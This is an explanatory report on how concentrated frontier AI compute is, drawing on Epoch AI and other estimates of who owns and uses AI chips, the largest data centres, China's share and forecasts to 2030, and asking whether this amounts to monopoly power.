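# Concentration of frontier AI compute, and whether it amounts to monopoly power

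## What do compute, frontier capability and concentration mean?

Compute is the computing capacity of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies research, train and run artificial intelligence models. A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the best in existence, and a frontier capability is something that only the most capable current models can do. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market or a resource. AI compute is concentrated because a handful of firms own most of the chips. Frontier capability is also concentrated, because a handful of developers, not always the same firms, build the leading models. Whether any of them holds monopoly power is harder to settle, because a firm can own many chips but have little control over prices, or build one of the best models on chips that another firm owns.

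### Chips and clusters

A conventional processor does its calculations mostly in sequence. AI models need vast numbers of calculations that can run at the same time, and graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw video-game images, suit that work well. GPUs are by far the most common AI chips, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a survey of the industry for competition officials. Large technology companies also design their own AI chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium.

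One chip would take far too long to train a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns and uses AI chips, calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that the processor in a 2024 iPad would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers therefore use clusters, in which thousands of chips work on one job and exchange data continuously. Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. It needs liquid cooling because air cannot carry the heat away fast enough. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle. Epoch AI estimated its cost at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years.

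### The three uses of compute

Developers use compute for research experiments, final training runs and serving. In research experiments, staff test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. A final training run produces the finished model. Serving, also called inference, means running that model to answer users' requests, and it continues for as long as the model has users.

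The final training run is a small part of the expense of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind its released models. The same calculation gave 12 per cent for Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had published their accounts in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These shares depend on assumptions about chip prices and how heavily the chips were used, and they measure spending rather than the number of calculations performed.

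That matters for how long a developer's lead can last, meaning the time before another developer reaches the same capability. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer should be able to repeat the result for much less. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their figures and found the evidence inconclusive.

The share of compute that goes to serving customers varies. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving in 2025. Epoch AI also calculated from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's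 $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Developers can move the chips they control between uses, so the split partly reflects how they choose to balance serving current customers against developing the next model.

### Why there are two units

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express every chip as a number of Nvidia H100 GPUs, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion), then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

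Developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Some do disclose electric power, which is the input that decides where a large data centre can go, and so many public figures come in gigawatts (billions of watts). OpenAI gave its capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out how to get from there to H100e:

- Decide what the 1.9 gigawatts cover. Epoch AI thinks it about 90 per cent likely that they cover the computing equipment alone, without cooling and other overheads.
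- Estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia GPUs on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling at the time, after a short delay for installation.
- Turn watts into chips. An H100, with its share of the server and network, draws about 1,450 watts. A GPU in Nvidia's later GB200 system draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e.

On those figures, 1.9 gigawatts of H100s alone would be about 1.3 million H100e, and 1.9 gigawatts of GB200s alone about 2.3 million. OpenAI's mixed fleet comes to about 1.7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million. Capacity grows faster when measured in H100e than in gigawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's power capacity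 roughly tripled during 2025, while its H100e more than quadrupled.

A gigawatt figure for a data centre may refer to the chips, the servers, all the computing equipment or the whole facility. Epoch AI uses these four categories, each of which includes the one before it. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the Epoch AI figure for its chips alone. Some headlines also count capacity that does not exist yet. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had met its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early, but that total included three gigawatts that OpenAI had contracted, not necessarily built, in the previous 90 days.

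H100e counts only peak speed on paper, so it misses how better software and more efficient models can get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that the capacity to serve AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

### From the chip factory to the customer

| Step | What happens there | Main firms |
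|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Makes chips to other companies' designs | TSMC of Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel well behind |
| Chip designer | Designs the chip and much of the software that runs on it | Nvidia and AMD, which sell to others; Google and Amazon, mainly for their own data centres |
| Data-centre owner | Buys the chips, houses, powers and cools them, then uses them or rents them out | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle; smaller specialists such as CoreWeave |
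| Developer | Decides what runs on the chips, trains models and sells access to them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) |
| Customer | Pays for a subscription, or for each request that its own software sends to a model | Businesses, software makers and members of the public |

Nvidia had over 80 per cent of the market for AI GPUs, by an estimate that the OECD cites, but it has no factories of its own and depends on TSMC to make its chips. TSMC's management put the share of the world's AI chips made with its technology at 99 per cent in 2024. TSMC buys the machines that print the finest circuits from ASML, a Dutch company with no working competitor in that technology, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the memory chips. The OECD attributes the high barriers to entry to the capital needed, the technical difficulty and economies of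 scale. These are all forms of concentration in chip supply, whereas "concentration of compute" here refers to concentration among the firms that buy the chips.

The owner of compute holds title to the chips, and the user decides what runs on them, often under a rental contract. Sometimes one company is both. Google designs TPUs, owns the data centres that house them, develops its Gemini models there and rents capacity to other developers, including competitors. Other companies are linked financially. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud division its primary training partner. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032.

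Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which host it on their own cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that this hosting used roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic earns money from those chips but may not be able to switch them to research.

### Three claims that people run together

Three claims about AI compute need separate evidence: a few firms own the chips, a few firms have the best models, and one firm can dictate terms. People often treat each claim as following from the one before it.

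Ownership is the easiest to establish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five American hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), hold over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. But all except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of what they own, and Google and Meta also use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend content.

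A ranking of companies by their best models would look different from a ranking by the compute they own. Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest owners, yet Epoch AI judged their in-house AI labs much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and they were not necessarily the five with the best models. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic.

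Anthropic uses far more compute than it owns. It was running about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate, and its cloud partners owned virtually all of it. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reported from the company's own accounts that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. Even for its own planned data centres, Anthropic plans to rent the compute from partners, who will secure the sites and power and run the buildings, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

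So a developer can reach the frontier without owning chips, but it still depends on the firms that own them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it, and Anthropic warned prospective investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". How much a supplier can demand depends on how easily the developer can switch to another. Anthropic also told the investors that it had spent years building software that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

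Having the best model is not enough to show monopoly power either. Epoch AI argued in its review of 2025 that frontier models had a fairly small lead, and that their capabilities were likely to be widely available in less than a year. Much of this spread happens through open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run them. If Epoch is right, a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose its advantage, but one that kept improving them might not.

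### Market power and monopoly power

Economists and lawyers have more exact names for "dictating terms." Market power is the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level. Monopoly power is one firm's substantial and lasting power to control prices or exclude competitors.

Market power and monopoly power differ mostly in degree. The Justice Department's *Competition And Monopoly* was withdrawn in 2009 but is still useful for the Supreme Court definitions it collects. It gives the example of a dry cleaner that has a trace of market power, because some customers will pay a little more to avoid walking another block or two to the next shop, but is not a monopolist. Even monopoly power is legal in the United States if a firm gained it with a better product, according to guidance from the FTC, one of the country's two federal competition agencies. An oligopoly is a market with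 only a few sellers, each of which must consider what the others do. Prices there can be high even though no single firm controls them.

A shortage alone can also cause high prices. The price of an hour of GPU time rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI named heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Large and small owners could all charge more to rent out their chips. Economists call such income a scarcity rent, and it can arise without a monopoly. The case for market power would be stronger if an owner could keep the price high by withholding capacity, and if the price stayed high after competitors had time to install more chips.

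## Who owns the largest AI compute today, and who uses it?

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. OpenAI owns almost none, but it probably used more than any other developer at the end of 2025. These estimates come from two Epoch AI data sets. *AI Chip Owners* covers the companies that own the chips, and *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the developers that use them. Chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft therefore count as Microsoft's in the first and as OpenAI's in the second.

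### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by then, so the five held the equivalent of roughly 14 million.

Google had computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Google's own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Meta had the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, mostly in Nvidia GPUs with some from AMD. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had about 7 million.

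Google's lead depends on its TPUs. Its Nvidia chips amounted to only about 1.2 million H100e, less than Meta's. H100e doesn't account for differences in memory between TPUs and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where computing speed is usually the limit.

The remaining 29 per cent belongs to Chinese companies, SpaceX (which bought xAI and runs it as SpaceXAI), specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many other buyers. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this last group.

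### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of chips sold, mainly from chip companies' revenue and average prices, then assigns the chips to owners. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. For xAI, it counts the chips in the company's data centres. It assigns most AMD chips to Meta and Microsoft based on estimates from 2024, though the researchers are less sure these still hold for 2025.

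Nvidia takes more work, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and sells them to many companies. The researchers estimate its customers' shares in three steps:

- Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. The figure is usually about half, although the group of customers it covers varies.
- Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each large customer buys. They put Microsoft at about 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, which is about 21 per cent of its data-centre revenue.
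- The researchers check these shares against what the customers spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of 11 per cent, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, just as Meta was building AI data centres quickly. They raised its share to about 13 per cent.

By these estimates, the five hyperscalers accounted for just over 55 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Their share of all AI compute is higher, mainly because Google and Amazon also have large numbers of chips they designed themselves.

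The total for the five is more certain than the split between them, because Nvidia's own statements limit how far off the total can be, while the split relies on analysts' estimates that mostly date from 2024. The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that its sales to other customers grew faster in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that the top five fell to slightly over half of its data-centre revenue.

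Counting every TPU as Google's will also become less accurate, because Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

### The users

Epoch AI published its estimates of use in September 2026. They include all the chips available to a developer for research, training and serving, even if some sit idle at times.

| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (million H100e) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
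|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | SpaceX |

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the divisions of Google and Meta that build frontier models. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is uncertain because their estimated ranges overlap so much. Epoch AI is much more confident that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, partly because OpenAI raised about 50 per cent more money in 2025. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Its figure is 0.64 million in the Epoch AI documentation, slightly higher than in the announcement.

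The evidence is better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, but the main evidence for Anthropic's is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have been biased in describing a competitor, so Epoch AI gave the figure a wide margin of error.

Spending and data centre capacity both help to check this estimate. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI, whereas the memo implies that it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many TPUs and Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a second Amazon site in Mississippi probably gave Anthropic up to 200,000 more. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia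 chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

### Why the largest owner may not be the largest user

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its frontier division had only part of it. Epoch AI gets from Google's chips to DeepMind's in four steps:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025.
2. About 69 per cent of these chips were installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million.
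3. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of the cloud half, because businesses use Gemini through Google Cloud, and that DeepMind used 57 per cent of the other half.
4. Together that makes 46 per cent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

Only the split between Google Cloud and everything else comes from Google. The 35 and 57 per cent figures are informed guesses, and DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds.

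Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. That was almost 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending, and Google pays less for each unit of compute because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company. This suggests that DeepMind had at least as much research compute as OpenAI. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 per cent of all Google's compute. If so, adding the chips that serve Gemini to consumers would probably bring DeepMind's share to more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. However, Google also needs AI chips for many other things, including advertising, search, translation and self-driving cars.

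Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52 per cent of the running compute to Meta Superintelligence Labs, plus about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented from cloud companies. Meta's recommendation and advertising systems use most of the other 48 per cent.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. It then spent heavily on hiring AI researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute." Epoch AI estimates that the researchers' division gets between 33 and 80 per cent of Meta's compute, but calls this range "vibe-sy". The division may also build video generators or help improve advertising, so it is unclear which of its work should count as frontier work.

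Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own large amounts of AI compute but do not appear in the table of users. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to supply cloud customers. Epoch AI does not know how much compute Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI labs use. SpaceXAI was the exception at the end of 2025, because its parent company owned most of the chips it used and had not yet begun renting them to competitors.

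### When a cloud company serves the model

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers. It is debatable whether those chips belong in OpenAI's total. Until 2026 OpenAI received 20 per cent of the revenue from these sales and did not pay for the chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude and records all the revenue as its own, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total.

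The comparison therefore somewhat overstates Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. Including the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25 per cent, to about 2.2 million H100e. If Epoch AI instead left out the hosted chips for both companies, Anthropic's total would fall by about a tenth, to roughly 1.1 million H100e. OpenAI has more compute than Anthropic in both cases.

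Since a new agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft serves OpenAI's models. That weakens the case for counting the chips Microsoft uses to serve them as OpenAI's. The chips are still relevant to measuring how widely people use OpenAI's models.

### Why the five probably used less than half

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running.

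Chip companies record a sale when they deliver the chips, often to a firm that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre, where workers install them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Some delays are much longer, as in early 2025, when overheating reportedly held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months.

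Because sales are growing so quickly, even a short delay before chips start running makes a large difference. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 6.1 million of them, or 38 per cent. If it is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about 47 per cent, after adjusting for Google and Meta also having fewer chips running. The five therefore probably had less than half, but this is not certain, particularly as DeepMind's share of Google's chips could be well above the central estimate.

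OpenAI alone used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational compute. No developer was close to using most of it.

Google's and Meta's other products use much of the remaining compute, as do the many businesses that rent chips from cloud companies. Smaller AI developers use some too, along with companies that run open-weight models or build AI for images, biology and robotics.

### What changed in 2026

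These totals are for December 2025, and a lot has changed since then. The amount of new computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs, more than half the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025.

Anthropic has probably narrowed its compute gap with OpenAI. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than it spent on compute in the first half of the year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Spending is only a rough guide to capacity, because the two companies use different chips and pay different prices.

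SpaceX has become a major supplier of compute to competing developers. By the middle of 2026, its two Colossus sites in Memphis had about 1.4 million H100e, more than twice what SpaceXAI had used in December, but it had rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. It also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs (about 280,000 H100e) from October to Google, which was short of chips despite having more than any other company.

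### The largest data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these as the three largest sites in November 2026. The power figures cover computing equipment but not cooling.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Current power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 megawatts |
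| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 megawatts |

Anthropic uses the two largest sites but doesn't own the chips in either. Cursor, the third user of Colossus 2, makes coding software and has belonged to SpaceX since 2026.

The order of the three sites is uncertain. The researchers often infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and they expect about one estimate in five to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. The order also depends on whether the sites are ranked by electrical power or computing power. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing power, with the equivalent of about 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its newer Nvidia chips do more work per watt than the Trainium2 chips that Amazon installed at New Carlisle.

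No company has had the largest AI data center for long. New Carlisle became the largest by computing power in June 2025, and the lead changed hands at least six times over the following year among Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. Epoch AI found that the record size has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

Google owns the most compute but is missing from the top three because it spreads its chips across more than a dozen large sites, the biggest of which had about 310,000 H100e in May 2026. Even the largest site at the end of 2025, New Carlisle, had only about 3 per cent of the world's compute then in operation.

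The database behind this ranking covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites are easier to find than small ones, so the top of the ranking is probably more complete than the rest.

### China's share

Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. Their share had fallen over time. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute after the United States tightened export controls and official Nvidia shipments paused.

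China's 5 per cent share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate would raise China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 13 per cent. A separate estimate based on customs records puts about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States.

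Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American export rules generally allow. Epoch AI's ownership figures and smuggling estimates do not include this rented compute, so Chinese developers may be able to use more than these shares suggest. The estimates of use do not yet cover any Chinese developer.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much chip quality matters. It had about 81,000 H100e in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei is larger and had already reached about 130,000 H100e in January.

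Horinger has 18 per cent of the power capacity of Colossus 2 and gets less than half as much computing from each watt. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates, it also costs more per H100-equivalent of computing, at about $79,000 compared with $32,000 for Colossus 2.

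## Who is likely to hold the most compute through 2030?

Google will probably still own more AI compute than any other company in 2030, and the five American hyperscalers will probably still own more than half of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely to lead in compute use, though Google DeepMind could match either one. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would together control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. His prediction is much less certain, and SemiAnalysis has since lowered its forecasts for the whole industry.

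### Why OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid others

Patel explained his prediction in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. His argument starts with the annual cost and revenue of a megawatt of compute. A megawatt usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI earned less than that when it served GPT-4 on Nvidia's older chips, so it lost money. By mid-2026, Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million per megawatt.

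A developer with such a margin can spend it on more compute and outbid companies that earn less from the same chips. An owner that can't use its own chips as profitably has a reason to rent them to the highest bidder. SpaceX did so in 2026, renting chips to Anthropic and Google for what Patel put at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt.

Figures for a new site in Louisiana are similar. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports investors' and analysts' estimates that its 245 megawatts of usable compute could bring Anthropic $1.3 billion a month if all of it served customers. Leasing the chips might cost about $200 million a month. That would be about $64 million of revenue per megawatt each year, against less than $10 million in leasing costs.

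But only the chips that serve customers earn this much. Patel thinks developers have used about 40 per cent of their compute for serving and the rest for research and training. If each megawatt of serving earns $50 million, a developer averages $20 million per megawatt across all its chips. Anthropic's figures give roughly the same average, since at the end of July 2026 its annualised revenue was over $65 billion and it probably had about 3 gigawatts.

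That average limits how much the two developers can bid. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 per cent of the world's compute. They can afford those prices for a small part of their compute while cheaper contracts cover the rest. To pay that much for most new capacity, they would need much higher revenue or a lot of outside money.

Patel expects higher revenue, perhaps $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027. Anthropic's own projection, which Parekh reports as revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, is less favourable to his argument. If the company averages about 12 gigawatts that year, it would earn about $16 million per megawatt across all its chips, less than in mid-2026.

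### What Patel's figures add up to

Patel said in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. He estimated that the two would need 70 to 80 per cent in 2028 to reach 100 gigawatts between them, which he called "a very aggressive goal", but he wasn't predicting that they would get that share.

He expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028, and agreed that this would bring the total to around 200 gigawatts. OpenAI and Anthropic started 2026 with about 4 gigawatts combined. The table uses 45 per cent for 2027 and two possible shares for 2028.

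| Year | New capacity worldwide (gigawatts) | Share going to the two developers | Their total at the end of the year (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 13 |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 35.5 |
| 2028, if their share is half | 70 | 50% | 70.5 |
| 2028, if their share is three-quarters | 70 | 75% | 88 |

On Patel's own figures, the two developers would have less than half of the world's AI compute by electric power, since 70.5 gigawatts is 35 per cent of 200 and 88 is 44 per cent. Even with 80 per cent of the 2028 additions, they would have about 92 gigawatts. To reach 100, they would need 92 per cent of the additions, or about 80 per cent if the world added 80 gigawatts, which Patel treated as an upper limit.

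Patel's claim, however, is about usable computing power. He said the chips now going into data centres do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. OpenAI and Anthropic are getting a larger share of these chips than they had of the old ones, so their share of computing power is higher than their share of watts.

Suppose chips installed from 2026 onwards do four times as much computing per watt as those installed earlier. The two developers would then have about 42 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2028 if they took half of the capacity added that year, and 52 per cent if they took three-quarters.

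Better chips alone can't give the two developers a majority of compute. Their overall share is an average of their shares of each year's chips, weighted by computing power. If they never take more than half of a year's new compute, they can't end up with more than half of the total. Patel's prediction therefore requires them to take well over half of the new compute in 2028, and he doubted that they could do this at anything close to current prices.

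The world total is uncertain too. A total of 200 gigawatts in 2028 implies that the world had about 50 at the start of 2026, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates about 30 for that date. If the world started from 30 gigawatts, the two developers' share of watts would be 39 to 49 per cent. Patel also counts the chips that Amazon uses to serve Claude as Anthropic's, which raises the developers' share somewhat.

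### A slower path to the same result

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 from growth rates. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Its illustration starts at 20 per cent and assumes that the two developers quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so after *t* years it is:

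20% × (4/3)^*t*

This gives a share of 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. If the five years start at the end of 2025, the share would pass half in early 2029 and reach about four-fifths by the end of 2030. Epoch AI called the illustration naive, because nobody knows whether either growth rate will last.

Some evidence supported the growth rates when Epoch AI chose them. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Luke Emberson) found that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) found that OpenAI's spending was growing about three times a year. Each dollar buys more computing power over time, so computing power can grow faster than spending.

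If Anthropic's spending keeps growing faster than OpenAI's, Anthropic will probably become the larger user. At their recent growth rates, it would overtake OpenAI during 2027.

### Contracts and construction

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI, $672 billion for Anthropic, and $71 billion for Microsoft, which is third. These figures include some deals at their maximum value, and those deals may end up smaller. They also leave out chips that companies buy for their own use, so they show that the two developers dominate the rental market, which is only part of the world's compute.

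Forecasts of how much capacity will be running are much lower than Patel's. Measured AI, a newsletter about data-centre construction, projects that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, according to Parekh. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, which Epoch AI took to mean perhaps 12. Together the two companies would have about 21.5 gigawatts at the end of 2027, compared with 35.5 in the table. On these figures, they would take about a fifth of the new compute in 2027, rather than 40 to 50 per cent.

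These forecasts may be too low. OpenAI's forecast dates from May 2026 or earlier, and Patel said that his estimate for 2027 reflected contracts already signed. But a signed contract does not guarantee that a data centre will be built. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts by October 2026, of which only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts were for specific sites.

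The lower forecasts also make Google DeepMind a serious candidate for the largest single user. If Google keeps its current quarter of the world's compute and DeepMind gets between a third and two-thirds of that, DeepMind will have 8 to 17 per cent of the world total. Anthropic's projected 15 gigawatts would be about 8 per cent of Patel's world total for 2028. Patel named Meta and SpaceX as the only plausible companies for third place, which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's probable position near the top in 2025.

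### Whether the money will last

SemiAnalysis estimates that companies will spend about $11 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029. Patel said they could pay for about $6 trillion from their own cash and would have to borrow the other $5 trillion. The hyperscalers funded much of the earlier growth from profits, but now they spend nearly all the cash they generate and also borrow. Meta was paying 5 to 6 per cent interest, and Patel guessed it would be willing to pay 8.

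Matthew Klein (2026) calculated in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings was already equivalent to 2.5 per cent of the US economy in the third quarter of 2026. The average from 2009 to 2024 was 1.3 per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its compute. Once they have most of it, they can only grow as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI calculated that quadrupling their compute each year would then require the industry to more than double its spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

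In November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 28 per cent for 2028 and 40 per cent for 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The main reasons were slower revenue growth at the frontier developers and less available finance, especially for projects without a hyperscaler's backing.

The cut in SemiAnalysis's spending forecast overstates the fall in expected compute. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes most of the cut to lower chip prices. SemiAnalysis also cut its forecast of power demand by about a third, but 60 per cent of the reduction for 2030 came from assuming that each future chip will draw less power, not that there will be fewer chips.

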